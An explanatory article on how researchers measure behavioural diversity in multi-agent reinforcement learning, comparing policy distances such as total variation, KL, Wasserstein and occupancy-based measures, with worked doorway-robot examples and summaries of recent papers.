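# Measuring Diversity in Multi-Agent Populations by the Distance Between Policies

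## What does it mean for agents in a population to be alike or different?

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, several agents learn by trial and error in an environment they share. An agent is anything that repeatedly receives information and chooses an action, such as a simulated robot, a player in a video game, or a program that plays cards. People who train such agents often want to know how varied they are. A football team whose five players all chase the ball is less varied than one in which a player has learned to keep goal, and a robot that has practised only with near-copies of one partner may work poorly with a different one. The usual way to measure this variety is to give two agents the same situations, measure how far apart their choices are, and repeat this for every pair.

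A small example supplies most of the vocabulary. Two delivery robots, A and B, face each other across a doorway wide enough for one. Each receives an *observation*, the information it has before it acts, which here is the single fact that another robot stands opposite. Each then picks one of three actions: go, wait or back up. If exactly one robot goes, both receive a *reward* of 1, the quantity that training tries to increase. If both go they collide, if neither goes nothing happens, and either way the reward is 0. One run from start to finish is an *episode*. (Most episodes last many steps, and agents learn to maximise the sum of rewards over all of them, the *return*. This one lasts a single step to keep the arithmetic short.)

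A *policy* is an agent's rule for acting, given as a probability for each action under each observation. Suppose robots A and B meet at a doorway where exactly one of them should go. A goes with probability 0.8, waits with probability 0.1 and backs up with probability 0.1, while B's probabilities are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The probability that exactly one goes is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. If both robots follow A's policy, it is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. It is at most 0.5 for any shared policy, because 2*p*(1 − *p*) is largest when the chance *p* of going is 0.5. Agents with the same policy are *homogeneous* and agents with different policies are *heterogeneous*, so heterogeneous robots can do better at this doorway than homogeneous ones.

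Formally, the doorway is a small partially observable Markov game. The world has a state, each agent gets its own partial view of it, and the agents' joint action, along with some chance, determines the next state and each agent's reward. The agents' rewards may coincide, conflict, or do some of each. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (McKee, Leibo and colleagues, 2021) uses one game of each kind, in that order: a shared kitchen, capture the flag, and an orchard where picking too many apples stops them growing back. It also uses a fourth game about traffic. When a single observation is not enough to act on, as in many card games, the policy takes the agent's whole history of observations and actions as input.

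### Teams and pools

This literature uses "diversity" in two senses that are easily confused. One applies to a *team*, where the agents act in the same episode and diversity means division of labour. In *The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024) trained simulated footballers with identical bodies. Homogeneous teams often settled into chasing the ball together, while some heterogeneous teams produced a player who stayed in the goal.

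The agents in a *pool* may never meet each other. They are possible partners or opponents for another agent, and diversity is the range of behaviour that this newcomer has to be ready for. McKee and colleagues define it this way, as variation in the policies that an individual joining the population might face, and they acknowledge that the range can include useless behaviour. Research on ad hoc teamwork, where an agent must cooperate with competent teammates it has not met before, normally uses pools. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for such work, draws an agent's teammates from one pool during training and from a second, held-out pool for testing.

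A set of agents can have one kind of diversity and none of the other. In a hundred copies of a doorway team in which A always goes and B always waits, every team is as heterogeneous as a pair can be. But a newcomer who takes A's side of the door will meet a hundred robots that all wait, so as a pool of partners they have no diversity. A *population* in the broad sense is any set of agents under comparison, whether a team or a pool, so a diversity figure for a population means little unless it is clear which of the two it describes.

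Pools also bring in a pair of terms for testing. *Self-play* pairs agents with those they trained with, and *cross-play* pairs them with agents from separate training. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, give the standard definition for two players:

$$\text{cross-play score}=\frac{R(a_1,b_2)+R(a_2,b_1)}{2}$$

Here *a*₁ and *b*₁ are the first and second player from one training run, *a*₂ and *b*₂ are their counterparts from another, and *R* is a pair's expected return, so the score averages the two ways of swapping partners. With many runs, the returns form a matrix with the self-play results on its diagonal. The gap between self-play and cross-play is the average of the diagonal minus the average of all other entries. In the doorway example, if one training run ends with "A goes, B waits" and another with "A waits, B goes", each team scores 1 in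 self-play. With partners swapped, either both agents go or both wait, so cross-play is 0 and the gap is as large as possible.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained by self-play settled on one of the nine, earned the full point with their own partner, and failed entirely with agents from other runs. If two strangers each pick one of the nine at random, they match one time in nine, for an expected score of about 0.11. They do better by choosing the 0.9 lever, which they can agree on without conferring because it stands out. Cooperating with a partner never met in training, without time to adapt beforehand, is called *zero-shot coordination*.

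A single training run does not directly show such a clash. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) has AI coding agents write policies for cooperative games, and its instructions state that the agents cannot measure cross-play from within their own run. The agents may use self-play to check basic competence but must rely on judgment for everything else.

### Why agents become alike

Agents are often alike by design. *Parameter sharing* means training several agents with one set of neural-network weights, so that the network has more data to learn from. *Guidelines for Applying RL and MARL in Cybersecurity Applications* (2025) explains that sharing in effect multiplies each training batch by the number of matching agents, since the network learns from all their experiences. The drawback is that matching agents then behave identically.

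Agents with separate networks can also learn the same policy if their rewards favor the same behavior. Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023), in *System Neural Diversity*, gave each of four simulated robots its own network and a destination. Robots learned the same policy if they shared a destination and different policies otherwise. When all four had the same destination, the average distance between their policies fell to nearly zero. In that case, robots with shared weights reached the same reward with noticeably less training than robots with separate networks.

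A shared reward does not always have this effect. Robots heading for a common destination can mostly ignore each other, but robots that need to use the same doorway must take each other into account, so a shared reward favors different behavior.

Training data may reinforce existing similarities between agents. Agents that act alike visit a narrower set of situations, so they learn from a narrower set. Bettini and colleagues suggest this is why their homogeneous football teams coped worse with an unfamiliar opponent. The explanation is plausible, but it was made after the fact.

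Whether likeness helps depends on the task. *Prism* (2026) compares agents that fully share a policy with agents that have separate policies on several benchmarks. The shared policy did better in a foraging game and in StarCraft battles, where good play mostly means heading for the same food or shooting the same nearest enemy, because it needed fewer samples to learn. Separate policies did better on tasks that required the agents to act differently.

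A popular compromise is to keep the shared weights and add an identifying number to each agent's observation. The network can then learn, for example, to go when the number is 1 and wait when it is 2. *Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Reinforcement Learning* (Bettini, Shankar and Prorok, 2023) calls the result *apparent* heterogeneity. It is awkward to measure because the number can defensibly count as part of either the observation or the agent. If it is part of the observation, giving two agents the same observation means giving them the same number, so the distance between them is zero. If it is part of the agent, the distance may be large. The *System Neural Diversity* paper measures only agents that do not share weights, which avoids the question.

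### Why behaviour and not weights

A trained policy is usually a neural network, but comparing two networks weight by weight doesn't reliably show how differently they behave, because very different weights can compute exactly the same thing. For example, a network might have one hidden neuron that multiplies its input by *w*₁, replaces negative results with zero, and multiplies what is left by *w*₂. The weights (2, 3), (6, 1) and (600, 0.01) all turn any positive input *x* into 6*x*. Although the three settings produce the same behaviour, the first two are about 4.5 apart when measured as points in a plane, and the first and third are nearly 600 apart.

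*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) catalogues many ways in which networks with different weights can compute the same function. The simplest is reordering, since swapping two hidden neurons together with their connections leaves the function unchanged. A layer of 64 neurons has about 10⁸⁹ orderings, so two agents with identical policies could easily have very different weights. Agents with nearly identical weights can also act differently. If an agent takes whichever action its network scores highest, and "go" leads "wait" by 1.00 to 0.99, a tiny change to one weight can reverse its choice.

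In reinforcement learning, Tenedini, Zamboni and colleagues (2025), in *From Parameters to Behaviors*, argue that a large set of weight settings maps to a much smaller set of behaviours. They note that policies with randomly drawn weights tend to be functionally similar. They also compressed the description of standard policy networks by up to five orders of magnitude while keeping most of the behaviours those networks could express. *Effective Diversity in Population Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) had already represented each policy by its outputs over a chosen set of states rather than its weights.

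Comparing weights is also impractical, because many agents worth comparing have no weights or have weights in incompatible shapes. The test pools in *JaxAHT* mix trained networks with hand-written rules and policies derived from human play. All these agents have in common is that one can give them an observation and see what they do.

### Body, goal, policy and outcome

Agents can differ in ways that have little to do with their policies. In the multi-robot paper, Bettini and colleagues separate physical differences from behavioural ones, and divide behavioural differences by whether the agents pursue the same objective. For example, two physically identical drones with the shared goal of monitoring a site have different policies if one surveys from a distance and directs the other to whatever needs a closer look.

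Hu, Pu and colleagues (2025) make finer distinctions in *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Agents may differ in what they observe, how the world affects them, how they affect the world, their rewards, and their policies. The definitions are all-or-nothing, so two agents are heterogeneous in policy if they respond to even one observation with different action probabilities. Almost any two separately trained networks would meet this definition, which is a good reason to also measure the distance between their policies.

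Differences in agents' bodies don't reliably predict differences in their policies. Hu and colleagues studied a StarCraft squad of two Marauders, seven Marines and a Medivac. In an easier battle, the ten units moved towards a common policy despite their different abilities. In a harder battle with the same squad, the measured differences closely matched the unit types. In other battles, where every unit was of the same type, the agents still divided up roles.

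Agents can have different policies and still get the same outcome. If A goes, the reward is the same whether B waits or backs up. A robot that always waits and one that always backs up have policies that are as far apart as possible, but they always get the same score with A as a partner. Tenedini and colleagues observe more generally that different action probabilities can lead agents to visit much the same situations because of how the environment is built. In the lever example, however, a difference that doesn't show up in self-play scores ruins cooperation with a stranger. A policy distance therefore shows that two agents act differently, but other measurements are needed to find out whether the difference matters.

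### What a measurement has to fix

Measuring a population's diversity requires choosing a distance between two sets of action probabilities, the situations in which to compare them, and a way to combine the distances between pairs. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) defines the distance as the share of situations in which two policies pick different actions. It takes these situations from *rollouts*, recorded runs of agents in their environment, in which one player acts at random and the policies from the pool take turns as the other. At every step, it compares the actions that all the policies would take. It then groups the pairs by family. One family contains 80 policies trained by reinforcement learning, and the other four contain five hand-written policies each. The learned policies were consistently far from all four hand-written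 families.

Measured diversity depends on which situations are sampled and how the pairwise distances are combined. Suppose robot A always goes at a doorway, robot B always waits, and both drive on in an open corridor. On a scale from 0 to 1, their distance is 1 if every sampled situation is a doorway, but 0.1 if nine in ten are corridors. If a third robot is an exact copy of A and only doorways are sampled, the three pairwise distances are 0, 1 and 1. The smallest is 0, the average is two thirds and the largest is 1. The smallest distance is the one to use for finding duplicates, while the average is probably better for comparing whole teams.

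## How is the difference between two policies calculated?

Most methods compare the action probabilities that two agents give for the same observation, and then average the result over many observations:

$$d(i,j)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal B|}\sum_{o\in\mathcal B} D\big(\pi_i(\cdot\mid o),\ \pi_j(\cdot\mid o)\big)$$

Here $\pi_i(\cdot\mid o)$ is agent *i*'s distribution over actions on observation *o*, $\mathcal B$ is the sample of observations, and *D* is some distance between two probability distributions. Many distances could serve as *D*, and they can give very different values for the same pair of agents.

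### Five distances

In the earlier doorway example, robot A goes, waits or backs up with probabilities *p* = (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), and robot B with probabilities *q* = (0.1, 0.8, 0.1).

*Total variation distance* is half the summed absolute difference:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_a|p(a)-q(a)|=\tfrac12(0.7+0.7+0)=0.7$$

Total variation distance runs from 0 to 1. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, note that it equals the smallest chance that a random draw from one distribution differs from a random draw from the other, across all possible ways of linking the two draws. The two robots would therefore act differently at least 70% of the time, even if their random choices were coordinated to make them match as often as possible.

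*Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence* averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}=0.8\ln 8+0.1\ln\tfrac18\approx1.46$$

Informally, the divergence from A to B is the extra surprise of someone who watches A while believing that it is B. The order matters, although swapping *p* and *q* changes nothing here, only because the two robots have the same three probabilities in a different order. If another robot always goes, the divergence from that robot to A is ln(1/0.8), or about 0.22. The divergence from A to that robot is infinite, because A sometimes waits and the other robot never does.

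*Jensen-Shannon divergence* avoids the infinity by comparing each distribution with their average, *m* = (0.45, 0.45, 0.1):

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q)=\tfrac12D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,m)\approx0.31$$

The average gives some probability to every action that either robot might take, so the result is always defined, as *Metrization of powers of the Jensen-Shannon divergence* (2023) notes. According to *Two tales for a geometric Jensen–Shannon divergence* (2025), the result also cannot exceed ln 2, about 0.69, even if the two distributions have no outcomes in common.

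*Hellinger distance* compares square roots of probabilities:

$$H(p,q)=\sqrt{\tfrac12\sum_a\big(\sqrt{p(a)}-\sqrt{q(a)}\big)^2}\approx0.58$$

With the factor of one half, the Hellinger distance ranges from 0 to 1. Gibbs and Su omit the factor, which would make the distance for the same pair 0.82. Published Hellinger distances are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same convention.

*Wasserstein distance* treats one distribution as a pile of earth and asks for the cheapest way to shovel it into the shape of the other. It needs something that the other four do not, a cost of moving from one action to another. The 2-Wasserstein distance squares each move's length, averages, and takes the root at the end:

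$$W_2(p,q)=\Big(\min_{\text{plans}}\ \mathbb E\big[c(X,Y)^2\big]\Big)^{1/2}$$

A plan pairs draws *X* from *p* with draws *Y* from *q*, and *c* is the distance between them. If all actions are one unit apart, the best plan moves 0.7 of the probability from "go" to "wait", and *W*₂ is √0.7, about 0.84. The 1-Wasserstein distance, which doesn't square the distances between actions, is 0.7, the same as total variation. Bounds proved by Gibbs and Su imply that these two measures are equal whenever all actions are one unit apart.

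### Which of these are metrics

A metric, in the mathematical sense, is never negative, is zero only for identical things, is the same in both directions, and obeys the *triangle inequality*, which means the distance from *i* to *j* is at most the distance from *i* to *k* plus the distance from *k* to *j*. Total variation, Hellinger and Wasserstein distance are metrics, but KL divergence is not.

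Jensen-Shannon divergence is symmetric, but it is not a metric because it violates the triangle inequality. *Lectures on Entropy. Part I* (2018) gives a counterexample that can be applied to three robots, where one always goes, one always waits, and one tosses a coin to decide. The coin-tosser is about 0.22 from each of the other two, so the triangle inequality requires those two to be at most 0.43 apart, but they are 0.69 apart. Taking the square root of the divergence gives a metric.

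The triangle inequality matters because a population has many pairs of agents. Bettini and colleagues value it because it puts an upper bound on the distance between two agents when their distances to a third are known. Hu, Pu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Policy Distance for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, rely on it when deciding which agents should share network weights. Two agents that each lie within ε of a third lie within 2ε of each other, so a rule that merges agents closer than ε should not split them until they are at least 2ε apart. Without the inequality, two agents could both be very close to a third but far from each other, which would make grouping agents by similarity unreliable.

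In their 2025 paper on heterogeneity, Hu and colleagues prove that averaging over observations preserves all four properties of *D*. In practice, however, a result of zero shows only that the two policies agree on the sampled observations.

### Continuous actions

Many robots choose a number, such as a speed, instead of an item from a list. Their policies usually output a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with a mean and a standard deviation for each observation. The 2-Wasserstein distance then has a closed form, meaning that one can compute it from those parameters without drawing any sample actions. For a one-dimensional action it is

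$$W_2=\sqrt{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2+(\sigma_1-\sigma_2)^2}$$

and for several dimensions, with mean vectors μ and covariance matrices Σ,

$$W_2^2=\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2+\operatorname{tr}\!\Big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2\big(\Sigma_2^{1/2}\Sigma_1\Sigma_2^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Big)$$

Suppose one robot's mean speed is 0, another's is 1, and both have standard deviation 0.1. The Wasserstein distance is 1, the difference between the means. When the deviations are equal, KL divergence is $(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2/2\sigma^2$, which here is 1/0.02 = 50. If training shrinks both deviations to 0.01, KL rises to 5,000, and it grows without limit as the deviations approach zero, while the Wasserstein distance stays at 1. Bettini and colleagues chose the Wasserstein distance largely for this reason, since policies commonly concentrate their probability near the mean as they train.

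The bounded distances have the opposite trouble. They hit their ceilings and stop there, as a third robot with mean speed 2 shows:

| Distance | Means 0 and 1 | Means 0 and 2 | Metric? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 1.00 | 1.00 | yes |
| KL divergence | 50 | 200 | no |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.69 | 0.69 | only its square root |
| Hellinger (0 to 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 | yes |
| 2-Wasserstein | 1 | 2 | yes |

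(All standard deviations are 0.1, and values are rounded.) The KL row also breaks the triangle inequality, because the two steps of 50 add up to only 100, but the direct distance is 200.

Wasserstein distance also has drawbacks. It depends on units, so recording speed in centimetres per second instead of metres per second multiplies it by 100, while the other four measures stay the same. If an action combines a speed with a steering angle, someone has to decide how many degrees count as much as one metre per second. Wasserstein distance also doesn't measure how easily an observer could tell two agents apart. If both robots' speeds had a standard deviation of 10, their Wasserstein distance would still be 1, but their total variation distance would drop to 0.04 and their speeds would be nearly indistinguishable.

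### When action numbers mean nothing

Software stores a list of actions as numbers, but the numbering can be arbitrary, so the gap between two numbers can be a poor measure of the cost of moving probability between those actions. Hu and colleagues give an example with five actions, in which agent A always picks action 1, B always picks action 4, and C always picks action 5. With the gaps as costs, the Wasserstein distance is 3 between A and B but 1 between B and C. If action 1 is "move left", action 4 is "shoot" and action 5 is "heal", this difference is meaningless, and renumbering the actions would change it. The Hellinger distance is 1 for both pairs.

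The problem comes from the distances assigned to pairs of actions, so the simplest fix is to set the distance to one for every pair of different actions, or just use total variation. *RevengeBench* (2026), a benchmark for reconstructing game-playing programs from their behaviour, does this for unordered actions, such as the direction of a move in the game BattleSnake. It calls a same-or-different score "the only honest summary" of such actions, because no direction is almost right. For actions with quantities, such as raise sizes in poker or turn rates in a tank game, it uses graded distances. That seems the right default, because a same-or-different score would treat a raise of 100 chips as no closer to a raise of 101 than to a raise of 1,000.

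The calculation doesn't cover agents with different sets of actions, or with output distributions of different shapes, such as a Gaussian and a distribution with two peaks. *Graph-SND* (2026), which builds on Bettini and colleagues' measure, requires agents to share observation and action spaces, and notes that comparing agents with different spaces would need a map from one space to the other.

### Multi-agent policy distance

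Hu and colleagues' multi-agent policy distance, or MAPD, learns such a map. It compares agents through a *latent representation*, a short list of numbers in which a neural network summarises what an agent does on a given observation. The procedure has four steps:

1. Hold the agents' policies fixed, collect observations, and record the full action distribution that each agent gives for each one. (A network trained on single sampled actions would need far more data to recover these distributions.)
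2. An *encoder* network takes an observation *o* and an agent's action distribution $\pi_i(\cdot\mid o)$, and outputs a distribution over latent variables, $p_i(z\mid o)$.
3. A *decoder* network takes the same observation and a sample *z* from the latent distribution, and tries to reconstruct the action distribution. Training adjusts both networks to reduce a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E_{z\sim p_i(z\mid o)}\Big[D_\Pi\big(\hat\pi(\cdot\mid z,o),\ \pi_i(\cdot\mid o)\big)\Big]+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_i(z\mid o)\,\|\,p(z\mid o)\big)$$

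4. Discard the decoder and compare the agents' latent distributions:

$$d_{ij}=\int W\big(p_i(z\mid o),\ p_j(z\mid o)\big)\,do$$

The first term of the loss penalises poor reconstructions $\hat\pi$. The second pulls every latent distribution towards one standard Gaussian, $p(z\mid o)$, so that all agents have distributions of the same type in the same space. The measure $D_\Pi$ is used only to train the networks, so it need not be a metric, and squared error is enough. *W* is a distance such as Wasserstein. In practice, an average over observations from the task replaces the integral. If agents have observations of different lengths, the method pads them to a common length.

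Hu and colleagues tested MAPD on 15 simulated agents in three colours, five of each. Every agent had its own network and had to reach the landmark of its colour without collisions. After 10,000 training steps, they used only 100 steps of data to train the encoder and measure the distances between agents. They published the distances for the first two agents of each colour, which were all below 1.1 for same-colour pairs and above 2.1 for different-colour pairs. The gap remained when they shuffled the order of the numbers in the agents' observations so that agents no longer had matching inputs.

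The separation is clean, but the problem is easy, since anyone could have grouped the agents by looking at them. The distances have no absolute meaning because their scale depends on the encoder. One same-colour pair was 0.84 apart, and the test doesn't show whether this is a real difference between two agents doing the same job or an effect of the method. The terms of the loss also conflict, and a strong second term would move all the latent distributions closer together, shrinking the distances between them.

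MAPD removes the dependence on arbitrary numbering, but its reconstruction loss rewards the encoder only for keeping actions distinguishable. Nothing in the loss makes "turn slightly left" lie closer to "turn left" than to "turn right". Hu and colleagues also state that a MAPD of zero implies identical network parameters, but this is not true in general, because different weights can produce the same policy.

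#### Restricting the distance to one aspect

A variant of MAPD ties the representation to consequences. Its decoder predicts a chosen feature *c* of what happens next, instead of reconstructing the action distribution. The first term of the loss becomes the negative log-probability that the decoder assigns to the feature's actual value. This encourages the encoder to keep only information relevant to that feature. Ordinary MAPD is the special case in which the feature is the action itself.

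In the landmark task, Hu and colleagues first compared policies by each agent's distance to landmark 1 at the next step. The policies of agents of different colours were about three times as far apart as those of agents of the same colour. When they instead used each agent's distance to its own landmark, the policy distance for every pair was below 0.01. The same agents therefore count as specialists if the measure is based on approaching landmark 1, but as near-duplicates if it is based on approaching their own landmark. Both results are correct, so a user has to know which behaviour they care about.

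### Differences in senses, bodies and goals

In December 2025 Hu and colleagues extended the method beyond policies. They start from any function *F* that describes an agent, feed both agents' versions of it the same input *x*, and weight each comparison by how often that input occurs:

$$d^{F}_{ij}=\int D\big(F_i(\cdot\mid x),\ F_j(\cdot\mid x)\big)\,p(x)\,dx$$

Different choices of *F* give five distances:

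| Type of difference | Input that is the same for both agents | Output compared |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | State of the whole world | What the agent observes |
| Response transition | World state and everybody's actions | The agent's own next state |
| Effect transition | State and action of the agent, and of everything else | Next state of everything except the agent |
| Objective | World state and everybody's actions | The agent's reward |
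| Policy | The agent's observation | The agent's action |

Transitions are the rules for how the world moves from one state to the next. A slow robot and a fast one differ in response because the same command moves them by different amounts. A robot that pushes nearby objects away differs in effect from one that attracts them.

The effect distance takes a lot of computation because it requires integrating over four sets of variables. Often the functions it needs are unknown, and only records of what happened are available. For such cases, the paper trains a network to predict an agent's next state, next observation and reward from its current state and action, a combination it calls a *meta-transition*. Comparing agents' meta-transitions gives a single measure of how differently the environment responds to them.

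Hu and colleagues built six versions of a landmark task with two groups of two agents. In four versions, the groups differed in one respect: the order of their observations, their top speed, the force they exerted on nearby objects, or the landmark they had to reach. The distance corresponding to that difference distinguished the two groups each time. The last two versions combined several differences, and the meta-transition distance between groups grew accordingly. This distance was also much the same whether the agents shared all their weights or none, while the policy distance depended on how training had gone. Measuring both distances could help distinguish agents that differ because their circumstances differ from agents that have divided up the work on their own.

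The meta-transition distance can't be used to confirm that two agents are identical, because the network receives each agent's identity number as an input and may learn slightly different representations for agents that are exactly alike. The distance also involves some judgment about weights. A reward is one number and an observation may be a hundred, so the method copies the reward many times to give it enough influence on what the network learns. The number of copies presumably affects how much a difference in goals adds to the distance.

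### Trajectories and occupancy measures

All the policy distances so far compare one decision at a time, but a single decision can affect everything that follows. Suppose robots A and B reach a fork, where A turns left and B turns right. After the fork, both robots drive straight ahead, whichever corridor they are in. If one step in ten is at the fork, their average total variation distance is only 0.1, even though they spend the other nine steps in different places.

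One remedy is to compare whole *trajectories*, the sequences of states and actions in an episode. A policy and an environment together give each trajectory τ a probability. For a single agent it is

$$P_\pi(\tau)=\rho_0(s_0)\prod_t \pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

where ρ₀ gives the chances of the possible starting states and *P* the chances of each next state. One can apply any of the earlier distances to two such distributions. A and B have no trajectory in common, so their total variation distance is now 1. In real environments the number of possible trajectories is astronomical, and researchers use summaries. Hu and colleagues' survey of earlier work includes a method that turns each episode into a vector and measures the straight-line distance between vectors. Other researchers have built trajectory distances into training, to push policies apart.

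An *occupancy measure* drops the order of events and keeps only how often each state and action occur together. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *AutoQD*, use the standard definition:

$$\rho^{\pi}(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,P(S_t=s,\,A_t=a\mid\pi)$$

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. If the two robots drive on forever and γ = 0.9, A's occupancy measure puts 0.1 on "at the fork, turn left" and 0.9 on "in the left corridor, drive on". B's puts 0.1 on "at the fork, turn right" and 0.9 on "in the right corridor, drive on". The two measures don't overlap, so the total variation distance between them is 1.

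If the agent can observe the full state and its policy needs no memory, occupancy measures and policies correspond one to one, except that the measure doesn't determine what the policy would do in states it never reaches. When policies can use memory, different policies can have the same occupancy measure. Suppose one guard picks one of two doors at random on the first night and alternates from then on, while another tosses a coin every night. Each spends half the time at each door, so their occupancy measures are identical, even though only the first guard's choice can be predicted from the night before. Comparing trajectories does distinguish them. Over ten nights, the alternating guard follows one of two sequences and the coin-tosser any of 1,024, so the total variation distance between their trajectory distributions is about 0.998.

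Occupancy measures are also awkward when several agents act at once, because what an agent encounters depends on its partners. Its measure changes when its partners change, even if its policy stays the same. Two identical robots that start at opposite ends of a warehouse will also appear different, because they visit different shelves. Bettini and colleagues describe one earlier distance between occupancy measures, designed for zero-sum games, as computationally intractable in more general games.

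Action distances avoid some of this. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists as an advantage that they capture an agent's decision even when luck in the environment changes the outcome. They require access to the agent's internals or a great many logged decisions, and a way to match comparable states. An action distance is probably better for finding out whether two teammates follow the same rule, while a trajectory or occupancy distance is better suited to finding out whether two members of a pool would take a newcomer to different places.

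To make the comparison practical, Hedayatian and Nikolaidis use *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD. It applies a list of functions φ to every state-action pair, averages the results for each policy, and takes the distance between the two averages:

$$\mathrm{MMD}(\rho_1,\rho_2)=\big\lVert\,\mathbb E_{\rho_1}[\varphi(s,a)]-\mathbb E_{\rho_2}[\varphi(s,a)]\,\big\rVert$$

With the right functions, the MMD is zero only for identical occupancy measures and is a true metric. Hu and colleagues mistakenly group MMD with divergences that fail the triangle inequality, which this version satisfies. *AutoQD* approximates those functions with a finite set of randomly generated cosine waves. Each policy then becomes one vector, and the distance between two vectors approximates the MMD. The approximation improves with more recorded episodes and more waves, and very random environments may need many episodes.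 The user sets a width that determines how close two state-action pairs must be to count as similar.

### Behaviour descriptors

The oldest shortcut is to decide in advance what matters and measure only that. A *behaviour descriptor* is a short list of numbers that summarises a policy, such as the fraction of time that each foot of a walking robot touches the ground. The distance between two policies is then the distance between their lists. Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning*, work with descriptors that add up a signal *m* from every step:

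$$b(\pi)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t m(s_t,a_t)\Big]=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\rho^\pi(s,a)\,m(s,a)$$

The right-hand side follows from the definition of occupancy and shows that such a descriptor can miss differences between policies. Policies with the same occupancy measure always have the same descriptor, but policies with very different occupancy measures can share one too. At the fork, "share of time spent in the left corridor" separates robots A and B almost completely, but both have the same "share of time spent driving forward".

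*AutoQD* compares hand-chosen descriptors with automatic ones derived from its occupancy vectors. Both guided the same search for varied, high-scoring policies on six simulated control tasks, with three runs each. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis then evaluated the results on a grid defined by the hand-chosen descriptors, adding up the score of the best policy found in each cell. The automatic descriptors produced higher totals on all six tasks, and about twice the total on a four-legged robot called Ant. This is surprising because the search with hand-chosen descriptors was designed to fill the same grid used in the evaluation. The result is better evidence that automatic descriptors help a search explore than that they measure difference more accurately.

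The evidence on the second question is mixed. For a two-legged walker, the automatic descriptors mainly captured foot movements and missed gaits that lift the whole leg. For a running robot, they led to many policies that slid slowly forward through subtle joint movements. These policies differed from one another, but hardly in ways a user would want.

Features chosen by people can also miss important differences. Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues trained groups of five language models on mathematics problems and rewarded the members for differing in four hand-chosen features: how much Python code, mathematical typesetting and list-style formatting their solutions contained, and how often they explicitly checked their work. With one of the two base models, a classifier could then tell which member had written a solution 82% of the time, against 41% for members trained independently and 20%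 by chance. The members' accuracy on the problems fell by about one percentage point. But the paper acknowledges that they differed mostly in presentation and rarely in how they solved the problem.

In the submarine game Seaquest, one of the chosen descriptors was depth, which turned out to be a luckier choice. Independently trained policies all stayed near the sea floor. Training policies to differ from one another moved some of them into shallower water, and in four of five runs the best policy in the group stayed just below the surface and outscored every independently trained policy.

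## In which situations should the policies be compared?

A policy distance is an average over observations, so it depends on which observations go into the average. Suppose robots A and B from the doorway example are 0.7 apart in total variation when another robot faces them at a doorway, and 0 apart in an open corridor, where both drive on. Suppose also that they are 0.5 apart on sensor readings that neither robot met in training. In this table the policies stay fixed and only the sample changes:

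| Source of observations | Doorway | Open corridor | Never met in training | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sensor readings | 1% | 9% | 90% | 0.46 |
| The robots' own rollouts | 10% | 90% | 0% | 0.07 |
| Rollouts with a partner that lingers in doorways | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0.42 |

The random readings and the lingering partner give similar distances for very different reasons. With random readings, nearly all the distance comes from inputs the robots never receive in practice.

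Bettini and colleagues define their distance as an unweighted integral over all possible observations, whereas the 2025 formula of Hu and colleagues weights observations by frequency. Nobody can compute either integral exactly for a realistic task. In practice, the method of gathering observations sets the weights, whether or not the formula includes them.

### Random states

Random inputs are easy to generate and do not depend on which population is being measured, but most of them describe impossible situations. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* uses a cooking game in which an agent receives a five-by-five grid of cells, with 40 numbers per cell in some kitchens. If each of these 1,000 numbers could only be 0 or 1, there would be about 10³⁰¹ possible inputs. Almost all would be impossible in the game, such as one where a single cell is a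 wall, a cooking pot and both cooks at once.

*Effective Diversity in Population Based Reinforcement Learning* compares policies on randomly sampled states. Bettini and colleagues object that two agents could differ greatly on random inputs even if they act identically in every real situation. A neural network produces an output for any input of the right size, but training shapes its outputs for the inputs that occur during training and others like them. For other inputs, the output is largely a by-product of the random initial weights and the course of training.

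A simulator can exclude impossible situations by choosing agents' positions at random from those that are possible. This is a reasonable way to look for differences between policies in rare situations, but it still includes positions that trained agents never reach.

### The agents' own rollouts

Bettini and colleagues instead record the team in action. They take every observation that any teammate received and give it to both members of each pair:

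$$d(i,j)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal B|\,n}\sum_{t\in\mathcal B}\sum_{k=1}^{n}W_2\big(\pi_i(o_k^t),\ \pi_j(o_k^t)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal B$ is the set of recorded time steps, *n* is the number of agents, and $o_k^t$ is what agent *k* observed at step *t*. Bettini and colleagues argue that the agents have probably seen such observations in training, so their networks should give sensible outputs.

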